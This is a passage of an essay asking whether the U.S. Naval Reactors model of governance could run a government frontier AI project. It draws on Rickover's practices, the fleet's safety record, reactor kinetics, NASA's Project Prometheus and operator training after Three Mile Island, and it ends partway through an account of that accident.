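# Whether the Naval Reactors model could govern a state-run frontier AI project

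## What Naval Reactors is and which practices make up its model

Naval Reactors is the United States government office responsible for the nuclear power plants that drive the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It directs their design, oversees the companies that build them, trains the sailors who run them, writes the safety rules, and remains responsible for the plants until their last radioactive parts are buried. Captain Hyman G. Rickover, later an admiral, took charge of the small Navy branch that became Naval Reactors in August 1948 and stayed until 1982. According to the office's own annual report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), 69 nuclear submarines and 12 nuclear carriers were in operation at the end of 2025. Official papers usually call the whole undertaking, including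 its laboratories, shipyards and schools, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program.

Naval Reactors has a reputation for running a dangerous technology safely for a very long time. If a government set out to build the most powerful AI systems itself, could it run the project the way Naval Reactors runs its plants?

### Reactors, frontier AI and a state-run project

Uranium atoms split in the core of a submarine's reactor and give off heat. Water, kept under high pressure so that it doesn't boil, carries the heat through a sealed loop of welded piping to a steam generator. There the heat crosses a watertight boundary into a second loop, where the water is at lower pressure and boils. The steam turns the turbines that drive the propeller and make the ship's electricity, then condenses and goes around again. This is a pressurized-water reactor, and the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports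 in its public handbook that the Navy has built every nuclear warship since the late 1950s on this design. Because no step uses oxygen, the length of a submerged patrol depends mainly on how much food the crew can carry. A diesel submarine running fast has to come up near the surface within hours to recharge its batteries.

The main hazard is a release of radioactive material. According to Mueller and colleagues, this could happen in this type of reactor only if the fuel melted and the welded boundary around it then broke.

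Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. In training, thousands of specialized chips adjust a model's internal numbers, of which there are billions or more, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further rounds push it toward following instructions and finishing tasks. Engineers choose the data, the model's size and the training method, but they do not write its behavior line by line, and they learn much of what it can do only by testing it once it exists. The same model may write software, answer a medical question and look for security holes in a computer network.

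A state-run AI project would be one that a government directs and pays for, whether its own staff or contractors do the work. Naval Reactors is state-run in this sense, although private companies operate its laboratories, make its components and own two of the six shipyards that handle nuclear ships. A government would be doing something similar if it hired AI companies to train models to its specifications at government-owned sites.

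### The law behind the office

Rickover's position rested at first on an agreement he had worked out between the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled nuclear technology, and he held a post in each. When he retired, President Ronald Reagan put the arrangement in writing as Executive Order 12344, dated February 1, 1982, with the stated aim of "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program (Reagan Library 1982). The order sets up one unit in the Department of the Navy and one in the Department of Energy, the Atomic Energy Commission's eventual successor, and requires the same person to head both.

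That person must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, which rules out the typical political appointee. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, and the President must approve the choice. The term is eight years, though the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy can shorten or extend it if both agree. Between 1996 and 2012, Admirals Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald each served eight years, but their successor, John Richardson, left after three. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* reported that the present director, Admiral William Houston, was nominated for the full eight.

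Within the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer. The office is now also part of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, where the director ranks as a deputy administrator. The order gives the director direct access to both secretaries and to everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the plants.

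The order gives the office an unusually complete set of responsibilities, from research, design, purchasing and construction through testing, operation, maintenance and refueling to "ultimate disposition", along with training, radiation control and public safety. The office is therefore responsible for the long-term consequences of its own designs, which are expensive. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee that the program has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for demolishing inactive buildings. ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited an estimate of $6.5 billion and thought that the office could save billions of dollars and 15 years by handing more of the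 cleanup to another part of the department.

A president can normally revoke an executive order. In October 1984, however, Congress provided that the Naval Reactors order "shall remain in force until changed by law", according to the provision's history on GovInfo, the government's publishing service. A later president therefore cannot simply withdraw it. Congress moved the provision in December 2025, and Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* gives the current text as section 6102 of title 10, with the wording unchanged. Older documents cite the section of title 50 that it replaced.

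### Eight practices

People wanted to copy Rickover's method long before anyone thought of applying it to AI. Two historians at the Atomic Energy Commission, Hewlett and Duncan (1974), in *Nuclear Navy*, explain that they took on the program's history partly because they suspected Rickover had found a "magic formula" for developing reactors that others could use. They also warn that neither Rickover nor his staff had been able to define it. No official list exists, then. Eight practices do recur in the executive order, in the program's own accounts and in the histories, and together they make up what the following pages call the Naval Reactors model:

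1. One named, technically qualified person heads the program for a long fixed term.
2. That person draws authority from two departments at once.
3. Headquarters staff know the technology well enough to make the technical decisions themselves.
4. Dedicated contractor laboratories do the research and engineering, while resident representatives (government engineers stationed at a contractor's site who report to headquarters, not to the contractor) watch the work.
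5. The office selects, schools and examines operators, the people whose actions directly control a running plant.
6. Engineers build a full-scale prototype and run it on land before the same design goes to sea, and they leave wide margins between normal operation and failure.
7. Staff work to written procedures and report small faults early.
8. The office sets and enforces its own safety rules, in place of the civilian regulator.

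The use of two departments (practice 2) began as a tactic. According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, if the Atomic Energy Commission refused something, Rickover could answer that it was a Navy priority, and if the Navy refused, he could answer that it was a commission priority. Both departments still fund the work. The Department of Energy asked Congress for $2.39 billion for Naval Reactors for fiscal year 2027, and the Navy's budget covers other work, such as tests of the electric drive for its next class of missile submarine.

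Practice 3 sets the office furthest apart from ordinary government buying, in which an agency says what it wants and the supplier knows how to make it. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program states that headquarters makes all major technical decisions on design, procurement, operations, maintenance, training and logistics. That takes a staff who can argue with the designers, and Rickover built one by making his recruits study. Yang describes an 854-hour self-study plan in physics, chemistry and metallurgy, with field trips, and a master's degree in nuclear engineering that Rickover arranged with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The headquarters has stayed small next to what it controls. The two main laboratories, Bettis in Pittsburgh and Knolls in Schenectady, employ nearly 8,000 people and do only naval nuclear work, and the six shipyards employ about 70,000.

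Operator training is long and follows a fixed order. New enlisted sailors go first to a preparatory school and then spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School studying reactor theory and thermodynamics. They spend another 24 weeks at a working plant, either a land-based prototype or a retired submarine moored as a training ship. There they stand watch under instruction and must qualify, which means proving through study, supervised practice and examination that they can stand that watch alone. They must qualify again on the plant of each ship they join. Officers must later take an examination given by headquarters before they can serve as engineering officer, and must finish a course there before they can command a nuclear ship. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate personally, and Houston says he still interviews hundreds. By the program's own account, the training is meant to teach operators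 why a plant behaves as it does as well as what to do about it.

Naval reactors are small, fairly simple and inherently stable, so they can handle a sudden change in power without immediate action by their operators. Their fuel can withstand battle shock without leaking. Engineers use the prototype at the Kesselring site in New York to try new equipment under typical operating conditions before it goes to the fleet. Scientists in Idaho take spent fuel apart and compare its performance with what the designers predicted years before, which tests the calculations behind the next core.

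*Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) reports that anyone doing radiation work follows engineered technical documents under a supervisor's direct control, while separate radiation-control staff observe. Rickover collected carbon copies of everything his staff typed each day, including drafts, and read them at home at night. He expected people to bring him technical problems while they were still small. According to Yang, anyone in the office could challenge anyone else on a technical matter, including Rickover. Yet Williams (2026), the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration and an admirer of Rickover, describes him as "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry" in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a tribute on the fortieth anniversary of his death.

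These practices rest on Rickover's view of personal responsibility, which the program still prints in its handbook. He held that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual". In his view, a person who shares or delegates it has no less of it, and cannot escape it through ignorance or by blaming somebody else. He concluded that if nobody can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, then nobody was ever really responsible.

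In one case Yang describes, corrosion began to foul reactor valves, and Rickover held four people to account: the officer in charge of valves and pipes, the safety engineer, the project officer for the submarine, and the project officer at the site where the work was going on. On Rickover's reasoning, this was consistent with placing responsibility on a single individual, because each of the four was fully responsible for his own share and could not be excused by the involvement of the others.

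Practice 8 is the most contestable on the list. The executive order makes the director responsible for "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" for reactor safety and radiation, including as they affect the general public. The order does not mention the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants. So the same person builds the reactors, operates the training plants, writes the rules and judges whether the program has followed them. The order also gives the director oversight of procurement and fiscal management. Many engineering organizations separate these powers, on the theory that whoever is responsible for cost and schedule should not also hold technical authority, which is the power to set technical requirements, grant exceptions and stop work.

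The radiation limits give some idea of how the office has used this freedom. In 1967 it set a ceiling of 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year for any worker, when federal rules allowed an older worker to take considerably more. The federal annual limit did not match this until 1994. The office also kept a second limit, 3 rem in any quarter, for 35 years after the national advisory council on radiation stopped recommending one. It abolished that limit in 2022, judging that its local controls had made it unnecessary. By then nobody in the program had received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. Self-regulation was stricter than the outside rule for decades, but the office also made the 2022 decision itself, and an outsider has to take the reasoning largely on trust.

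The freedom has limits. The Environmental Protection Agency has run its own surveys of harbors that nuclear ships use, and its results were consistent with the Navy's. Federal and state officials also inspect the laboratory sites under the ordinary clean air, clean water and waste laws.

### The safety record

The usual argument for the model is its safety record. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation as of December 2024, with no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. With 97 reactors then operating, the total should grow by a little under a hundred a year, so it is probably near 7,800 by now. In 2023, Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years* gave a total of over 7,500 reactor-years, from 273 reactor plants and 562 cores, of 33 designs.

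The other common measure is distance. In July 2026, Williams put the total at over 179 million miles. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) has the same figure and counts it from 1948, although the first nuclear ship, the submarine USS *Nautilus*, did not get under way until January 1955.

Radioactive releases and radiation doses are also small. Mueller and colleagues report that the fleet and its bases together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in every year since 1971, less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. The average worker at the laboratories and prototypes received 0.005 rem in 2025.

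Nearly all of these numbers come from the program or its parent agencies. The handbook does cite university studies of submariners and shipyard workers, the largest a 2022 Johns Hopkins study of more than 370,000 people. According to the handbook, none found a cancer risk linked to radiation exposure. The record covers only reactor accidents, so it leaves out the two nuclear submarines that sank, USS *Thresher* in 1963 and USS *Scorpion* in 1968.

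There is a further limit that a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose reactor accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is then e^(−*rn*). With *n* at 7,600, that chance drops to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/7,600, or one accident in some 2,500 reactor-years. For a fleet of 97 reactors, this would mean one accident about every 26 years. By the usual 95 percent standard, then, the count makes any rate worse than that implausible. It cannot by itself show that the true rate is much better, although the design of the plants gives separate reasons to think so. (A constant rate is a crude assumption for a fleet whose designs have changed over seventy years.)

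The record also cannot show which of the eight practices produced it, because they began together under one man and the office has kept them together since. A government that copied only five of them would have no naval data on what to expect.

### Two objections

One objection to using the model for AI is that reactor physics was settled when Rickover began, while AI is open-ended research. The program's history supports the claim about physics. Scientists understood the theory of nuclear power in 1946, but the technology to put a plant inside a submarine did not exist. Rickover insisted, against the Atomic Energy Commission, that he faced an engineering problem, not a scientific one.

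Several of these practices depend on a settled understanding of how reactors behave. An instructor can examine a sailor on why a plant behaves as it does because the instructor knows. A written procedure works when its writer can foresee the states the machine will get into. A prototype on land is informative about the plant at sea because the physics is the same. People who train a frontier model have no comparable theory for predicting what it will do before they test it. If the objection holds, a state-run AI project could copy the organization chart and still lack the knowledge that made the examinations and procedures useful. But calling the understanding of reactors "settled" is a judgment made in hindsight. In the late 1940s, the Atomic Energy Commission generally doubted that a nuclear submarine was feasible.

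The other objection is that Naval Reactors had one narrow mission and one customer. The Navy wanted a plant that would drive a warship, and it could specify the speed, endurance and quiet it needed. There are only a few exceptions. The office developed the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which began operating in 1957 as the first full-scale nuclear plant built only to make electricity. It has also shared its technology with Britain since the late 1950s and is now helping Australia acquire nuclear submarines.

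The narrowness kept the work simple, and it also gives an office that regulates itself a strong reason to do so honestly. The customer's own sailors sleep a short distance from the reactor and depend on it for air, water and heat, so the Navy would be among the first to suffer from a bad design. This may explain why practice 8 has lasted. A government AI project would probably have to serve soldiers, intelligence agencies, scientists and economic ministries, who would want different things from the same model and disagree about how much risk to accept. Many of the people harmed by a failure could be outside the project, with no part in setting its rules.

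## How settled the science was: the Nautilus reactor and a later space reactor

The science Rickover inherited was only partly settled. By 1948 physicists could calculate how fast a reactor's power would rise or fall, but nobody could yet make fuel that would last for years in hot water inside a submarine. More than fifty years later, Naval Reactors took on a reactor for a NASA spacecraft, and again the physics was well established but the materials were new. The submarine project produced USS *Nautilus*, while the space project ended after eighteen months without a reactor. Comparing them gives some idea of which kinds of gaps in knowledge the office's methods can handle.

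### What physicists knew by 1948

Each uranium nucleus that splits also releases two or three neutrons. If, on average, one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction continues at a steady rate. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. By the time Rickover took charge in August 1948, operators had been running reactors for more than five years, controlling them by moving rods that absorb neutrons.

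It seems surprising that operators can control a reactor by moving rods, given how fast neutrons multiply. Reactivity, written *ρ*, measures how far a chain reaction is from a steady state. Each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before when *ρ* is zero, and about 0.1 percent larger when *ρ* is 0.001. A neutron in a water-cooled reactor typically lives for only about 0.0001 second before it causes another fission or is lost, so ten thousand generations pass every second. By this arithmetic, a *ρ* of 0.001 would multiply the power by 1.001^1000, or about 2.72, in a tenth of a second. After a full second the power would be about 22,000 times what it was, and no operator could move a rod in time.

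Reactors don't behave this way, because some neutrons arrive late. About 99.35 percent are prompt neutrons, released at the moment of fission. The other 0.65 percent are delayed neutrons, released when certain fragments of the split nucleus decay. Physicists write this delayed fraction as *β*, so *β* = 0.0065. The fragments decay at several rates, but for small changes in reactivity a single effective decay constant, *λ*, of about 0.08 per second is a fair approximation. At that rate, about 8 percent of the remaining fragments decay each second, and the average wait is 1/0.08, or 12.5 seconds.

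As long as *ρ* is smaller than *β*, prompt neutrons cannot keep the chain going by themselves. The power then depends on the supply of delayed neutrons. Let *P* be the power, measured as the number of neutrons in the core, let *ℓ* be the prompt lifetime of 0.0001 second, and let *C* be the number of fragments still waiting to decay. The power quickly settles at

*P* = *ℓλC* / (*β* − *ρ*).

Fission adds new fragments at the rate *βP*/*ℓ*, while decay removes them at the rate *λC*. Substituting the expression for *P* shows that the stock of fragments grows each second by *λρ*/(*β* − *ρ*) times its own size. The time it takes to grow by a factor of *e* is the inverse of that:

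*T* = (*β* − *ρ*) / (*λρ*) = 0.0055 / 0.00008 ≈ 69 seconds.

The same excess reactivity that would have multiplied the power by *e* every tenth of a second now takes more than a minute to do it. Treating each group of fragments separately gives a somewhat shorter time, though still close to a minute. The power jumps by about 18 percent at first, as the prompt neutrons adjust, then climbs slowly to about 37 percent above its starting level after ten seconds. An operator has time to notice the rise, think about it and drive in a rod.

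If *ρ* reaches *β*, the chain reaction can continue on prompt neutrons alone, a condition engineers call prompt critical. Not far beyond it, the power again multiplies in tenths of a second. An excess reactivity of 0.001 uses up about 15 percent of the safety margin before prompt critical. Designers can calculate how much reactivity each control rod adds as it comes out and limit how fast it moves. Physicists can check the calculation on a real reactor by timing how quickly the power rises and using that to calculate *ρ*.

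Pressurized-water reactors have a further protection. As the water heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons. Slow neutrons cause most of the fissions in these reactors, so the reaction weakens as the temperature rises. This is a large part of why naval plants are inherently stable.

Reactor technology was well enough organized to teach almost five years before a reactor went to sea. According to Yang, in *Rickover's Lessons*, Rickover and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a wartime nuclear site in Tennessee, set up a one-year course in the subject, and the first class started in March 1950. The school soon produced about 100 graduates a year. Its students came from Westinghouse, General Electric, the electric utilities, the shipyards and Naval Reactors.

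### What nobody knew how to make

A submarine reactor had to be small, hot and tightly sealed, and the equations above don't help with meeting those requirements. The most pressing unknown was the cladding, the metal jacket that keeps the uranium and its radioactive products out of the water. The metal has to resist corrosion in very hot water, absorb so few neutrons that the chain reaction doesn't stop, and keep its shape for years while neutrons knock its atoms out of place. In 1948 engineers had little experience of how that damage affects a metal.

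Other parts raised similar questions, which engineers had to answer by trial and error. The control rods needed a material that absorbed neutrons strongly and could survive in the same water. The pumps that pushed the water through the core could not use ordinary shaft seals, which leak slightly and would have let radioactive water into the closed hull where the crew lived.

The public record probably understates how much of this there was. Hewlett and Duncan had unrestricted access to the program's files, but they warn that secrecy rules kept them from describing the technology in as much engineering detail as the classified records do.

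Zirconium is the best-known case. The metal looked promising for cladding because it stays durable at high temperature and lets neutrons pass. But Yang reports that in 1949 the whole world had produced only about a shoebox of it in pure form. Purity matters because natural zirconium comes mixed with hafnium, a metal that is chemically almost identical and absorbs neutrons greedily. The two are hard to separate. (Hafnium later turned out to be a good material for control rods.)

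The Atomic Energy Commission had made a different division from Rickover's responsible for getting zirconium, and that division invited private companies to bid for contracts to produce it. None of them managed to scale up. In 1950, after a year's delay, Rickover got permission to have Westinghouse make the metal directly at the Bettis laboratory, and the Bureau of Mines worked with his office on purification. He opened production to competitive bids only after the process worked. Yang quotes Westinghouse as replying "Rickover made us do it" when the Secretary of the Navy later asked how the company had managed this.

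The story is secondhand and flatters Rickover, but if it is broadly right, it shows what the technical headquarters staff were for. The commission had treated zirconium as something to buy before anyone knew how to make it in quantity. Rickover's office kept the work in-house until engineers had solved that problem, and then went to the market.

Rickover's office also hedged by developing a second type of plant, cooled with liquid sodium, for USS *Seawolf*. The Navy later replaced that plant with a pressurized-water one.

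The program combined the materials, pumps and controls in Mark I, the full-scale prototype of the *Nautilus* plant, at the National Reactor Testing Station in the Idaho desert. It built the prototype inside a section of submarine hull, so everything had to fit as it would at sea. The prototype was running in 1953. Designers used cheaper methods for the living space, including a full-size mock-up of the crew's quarters in wood and cardboard, which Hewlett and Duncan show in a photograph.

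Although the rule was to build a prototype first, work on the prototype and the submarine overlapped. President Harry Truman initialed the *Nautilus* keel plate in 1952, before the Mark I prototype had made any power, so the shipyard was building the hull while engineers in Idaho were still finding out whether the plant worked. Rickover accepted that overlap, and it worked. *Nautilus* left for its initial sea trials on January 17, 1955, less than six and a half years after he had taken over the branch.

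The claim that the physics was settled holds for neutrons but not for most of the rest of the plant. But engineers could work on the materials problems one at a time. A strip of zirconium corrodes at much the same rate in a test loop on land as it does at sea, if the water has the same temperature and chemistry. Engineers could therefore measure an unknown property through patient testing and use the result in the next design. The government was also building the equipment for these tests, and in 1952 it started up a reactor at the same Idaho station specifically for testing materials.

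### Project Prometheus

Sean O'Keefe, who ran NASA from late 2001, wanted a spacecraft that could travel among Jupiter's icy moons on electric thrusters powered by a nuclear reactor. Congress authorized the project, called Prometheus, in February 2003 (Lehman, Clark and colleagues, *Experiences in managing the Prometheus Project*, 2006). It was meant to show that a reactor could run reliably in deep space for years, and to return scientific data from Callisto, Ganymede and Europa. In March 2004 the Secretary of Energy gave Naval Reactors the lead on civilian space reactors, according to NASA's *Project Prometheus Final Report* (2005).

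O'Keefe had once been Secretary of the Navy and knew the office's work. The Space Review's *Prometheus bound* also shows how little experience anyone had with reactors in space. The United States had flown one, in 1965, which ran at very low power for 43 days. The Soviet Union had flown many, but had never kept one running for more than a year.

Bettis, Knolls and the program's equipment contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, formed a joint team to design and deliver the reactor and the machinery that would turn its heat into electricity. According to the Naval Reactors Prime Contractor Team's *Prometheus Project Reactor Module Final Report* (April 2006), NASA required a plant that could supply about 200 kilowatts of electricity and run at full power for at least ten years in total, within a working life that NASA hoped to extend to twenty. NASA planned to launch in 2015.

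A space reactor has to run hot because a spacecraft has no air or sea to carry away waste heat. It can only radiate the heat, and a radiator small enough to fit inside a rocket must be very hot to radiate enough. An earlier government team had assumed that the coolant would leave the reactor at 1,350 kelvin. The naval team thought this too aggressive and lowered it to 1,150 kelvin, or about 880 degrees Celsius. That was still too hot for ordinary reactor core materials, and the fuel would be hotter than the coolant.

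The team narrowed a long list of coolants, fuels and engines to five combinations. It recommended the one in which a mixture of helium and xenon gas flows through the core and straight into a turbine, in a closed loop known as a Brayton cycle. Admiral Kirkland Donald, then the director, approved the choice in April 2005. The summary of his letter in *Space Nuclear Power* (Donald 2005) gives the reasons. The gas design had the fewest components to engineer. An inert gas is easier to handle than liquid metal, causes less corrosion, and doesn't freeze and need to be thawed remotely in space. The gas design would also be easier to test on the ground.

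Some of the team instead preferred a reactor cooled by heat pipes, sealed tubes that carry heat by boiling a fluid at one end and condensing it at the other. With many separate pipes, the loss of one would not matter much. The majority worried that a single cause could make many pipes fail together, and that nobody understood well enough how heat pipes fail. They also expected heat pipes to take longer to develop than NASA's schedule allowed.

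The Naval Reactors Prime Contractor Team made a similar choice on fuel, again giving up some possible performance for a design whose failures it understood better. It recommended uranium dioxide, which civilian plants had used for decades. Uranium nitride packs more uranium into a given space and holds on to the gases that fission produces, but the available data were sparse, and the nitride reacted with too many of the candidate cladding metals.

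Even with those choices, many unknowns remained. The engineers had too little data on how uranium dioxide swells, cracks and releases gas when it burns slowly at high temperature, as the mission required. The standard computer programs for predicting fuel behavior did not readily apply, because they were fitted to measurements from pressurized-water reactors. The team also did not know how long the fuel, its cladding and the rest of the core could sit together at those temperatures without damaging one another.

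Early tests were discouraging. Oak Ridge exposed candidate cladding alloys to heat and radiation for 1,100 hours, about 1 percent of the time they would spend hot on the mission. Alloys of molybdenum and rhenium had already turned brittle. Another alloy gave inconclusive results, and the program ended before anyone had mechanically tested the irradiated tantalum alloys. In separate tests of how metals slowly stretch under load, most of the effort went into restoring equipment that had gone unused for years.

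The larger problem was that the United States no longer had a fast reactor in which to irradiate samples. The design called for this type of reactor, in which neutrons cause fission without first slowing down. The team arranged to send specimens to Japan's Joyo reactor and aimed to insert them in May 2006. It judged that a fuel test there was feasible but would come too late for the early design decisions. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory's *Summary of NR Program Prometheus Efforts* concludes that existing reactor technology could not meet the mission's requirements, so the engineers would have had to design, develop and test at the same time.

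Launch accidents were a different kind of unknown. The reactor would stay switched off until it was safely in space, but the rocket might fail and drop it. The team had modeled an intact core lying in dry sand or flooded with water. A crash could also crush the core into a far more reactive shape, and nobody had yet determined whether the safety rod would still work. Adding neutron absorbers to the fuel was one possible remedy.

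NASA ended the work before the technical questions were answered. Its budget for the Jupiter mission fell by 26 percent in November 2004, and the launch slipped to 2017. The following February, the Government Accountability Office reported in *NASA's Space Vision* (2005) that every critical technology needed extensive further development before it could support a reliable cost estimate. By then NASA was already looking for a less risky first mission. O'Keefe left in February. His successor, Michael Griffin, called the Jupiter mission "too ambitious to be attempted", and in September 2005 NASA ended its collaboration with Naval Reactors.

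The Space Review puts NASA's spending on the mission at $463 million. A cost estimate released after the cancellation exceeded $21 billion, roughly twice what the Congressional Budget Office had guessed in 2004 without consulting NASA. JPL (2005), the NASA laboratory that managed the project, says in its final report that the partners never all signed the updated project plan, because word of the cancellation arrived first.

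Prometheus is not fair evidence that the Naval Reactors model failed, because Griffin objected to the whole mission and eighteen months is too short to judge whether the office could have delivered. The case does show that the model had relied on conditions outside the office. *Nautilus* had a customer who wanted exactly that ship, and the country was building the test facilities the work needed. For Prometheus, NASA set the requirements and the launch date, and Northrop Grumman was responsible for the electrical system, even though a fault there could affect the reactor. The naval team repeatedly called the schedule "aggressive" and expected that it would probably have had to make design decisions with incomplete data. The office had kept its technical standards but could not slow the project to meet them.

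Building the test and final versions at the same time was also riskier than it had been in 1952. NASA considered flying a test spacecraft before the Jupiter mission. But if it built both at once, any flaw found in the test flight would already be in the second spacecraft, too late to change, whereas the Navy could at least bring *Nautilus* back into port for repairs.

### The nuclear comparison in AI research

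Writers on AI governance have often looked to nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that try to draw lessons from it. These works cover early atomic research, rivalry between states, international treaties and agencies, and domestic safety regulation.

She reports several objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons at all. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and its development is fast and hard to predict.

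Hatz accepts the differences but thinks they weaken the comparison less than critics suppose. She argues that scholars often use it in ways that don't depend on close similarity. It gives them a vocabulary for strategic problems and lets them discuss ambitious proposals without sounding absurd. It can also help them identify policies that succeeded for nuclear technology but would fail for AI because of a specific difference.

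That last argument is a reasonable defense of asking about Naval Reactors, but it sets a fairly demanding standard, because the comparison is useful only if it identifies the difference that matters. Most of the objections Hatz lists are about weapons and relations between states. For instance, the difficulty of detecting AI is a serious problem for a treaty inspector but a much smaller one for a government running its own project on its own computers. The unpredictable pace of development matters more here. Naval Reactors deals with unknowns by testing, and tests of materials take years. If the technology changes faster than the tests finish, the results apply to a system that its builders have already replaced.

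Hatz reviews work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studies catastrophic risks, on how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. Ord concluded that a project with a lead over its rivals should not plan to leave safety work until the end, because ideas leak, rivals stay close behind, and little time would remain. Rickover had competition too, but the Soviet Union's first nuclear submarine came about three years after his, so he had time to spend a year or two on zirconium.

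### Three conditions

The cases of *Nautilus* and Prometheus suggest that Naval Reactors could govern its work because three conditions held. A government adopting the model for AI would need to find out whether those conditions also hold for AI.

The formula for the 69-second rise does not contain the prompt lifetime *ℓ*, so it works for a submarine reactor and also for a fast reactor in space, whose prompt neutrons live for a much shorter time. Fifty years later, the same theory applied to a completely different design, so the people on Prometheus could calculate how the chain reaction would behave in any core whose shape and materials they knew. The crashed core was difficult because they did not know its shape. The calculations are only as good as the engineers' description of the reactor, and Naval Reactors has spent a great deal of effort keeping its plants in states it can describe.

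In the worked example, the safety margin is *β* − *ρ*, which a physicist can measure on a running reactor without bringing it near the limit. Margins for materials are harder to measure because engineers have to test samples until they fail, under conditions like those in service. They could do that for zirconium in water, but for Prometheus they had an alloy that turned brittle after 1 percent of its planned time at temperature and no American reactor in which to repeat the test properly. The choice of gas over heat pipes fits the same pattern. Many separate pipes might well have been safer, but the majority could not say by how much and preferred a margin they could calculate.

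A margin of this kind also lets an office say no with some authority. An engineer who can show that a part will crack after three years has a better argument against a launch date than one who only feels uneasy. Without such a number, a technical authority would probably win few disputes over schedule.

Delayed neutrons give submarine reactor operators about a minute to respond, and much of the program's training teaches them to use that minute well. Prometheus would have had no operators on board, and a radio signal takes more than half an hour to reach Jupiter, so nobody on Earth could have answered an alarm in time either. NASA therefore wanted a spacecraft that could, within an hour, find and correct by itself any single fault that stopped its thrusters, and that could survive at least 50 days without instructions after a failure. The designers had to use spare parts and automatic controls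 to do everything a qualified sailor would have done on watch. They planned a plant that would regulate itself and recover automatically from disturbances, but the project ended before they had settled the detailed control procedures.

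## Operator qualification: American civilian nuclear power after Three Mile Island

A nuclear submarine carries several dozen operators, and the Navy trains each of them for more than a year before they join their first ship. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American electric utilities tried to apply the Navy's ideas about training and inspection to civilian plants, but without the central office behind them. Their experience therefore gives some idea of what qualification can do by itself.

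### How the Navy makes an operator

Two months after the accident, Rickover (1979) described the Navy's nuclear training step by step to a House subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*. The outline has hardly changed since. He said the classroom school lasted six months and the prototype training 26 weeks. The U.S. Navy's *Nuclear Ratings Overview* still lists 26 weeks for each, slightly more than the program's handbook does.

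Enlisted applicants needed a high-school diploma, a year of algebra with at least a C, and good scores on aptitude tests. Illegal drug use disqualified them, apart from occasional marijuana use before they enlisted, and a string of traffic violations could too. Officer candidates traveled to Washington, where several of Rickover's senior staff interviewed each one before he did. Senior naval officers kept asking him to drop the interviews and admit anyone with the right grades. He refused, partly because he thought interviews identified people who had good grades but would fail the course. He also believed some candidates could pass every course and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea. He offered no figures for this, and nobody can check it because the people he turned away never ran a naval reactor.

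The six-month school included about 700 classroom hours. Instructors gave weekly quizzes, a longer examination about every ten days and a four-hour final, and they could not use multiple-choice or true-false questions. Another instructor took each examination before students did, to find any faults. Instructors also had to pass a written examination every year. If an officer was failing, Rickover personally decided whether to remove him.

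At the prototype, students began with five weeks of lectures and then joined crews that ran the plant around the clock. Each student had to study about 60 systems by following the pipes and cables through the hull by hand, drawing each system from memory and answering an instructor's questions. This took about four hours per system. On a training watch, the instructor would ask what a step was for and what would happen if the student skipped it. Because some failures rarely occur, students spent about 65 hours talking through the procedures for them.

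An officer needed at least ten satisfactory watches in charge of the plant. At one prototype he stood about 180 hours of training watches, 70 percent of them at the stations of the people he would later supervise. Three examiners then graded a final watch independently, and all three had to pass him. One came from Rickover's field office, so the people running the plant could not pass a weak student on their own.

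On board ship, operators qualify again and keep practicing. Fleet examining boards, which the Chief of Naval Operations set up, then come aboard and test the crew as a whole, ordering drills on simulated failures and watching how the people on duty handle them. Commanding officers also wrote to Rickover regularly about problems with the plant and the training they had given.

Reliable figures for failure rates are hard to find. Former students' recollections range from about one in ten to well over half, depending on the class and the decade. Rickover said that failures rose as the program grew, and that the program responded with stricter entry requirements. Enlisted students had already learned an ordinary naval trade before nuclear school, so those who failed could go straight to a conventional ship, which must have made it easier for examiners to fail them.

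### The accident and its operators

The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Unit 2, was a pressurized-water plant like the Navy's but much larger. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed its steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve on the main cooling loop opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had signaled it to close. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

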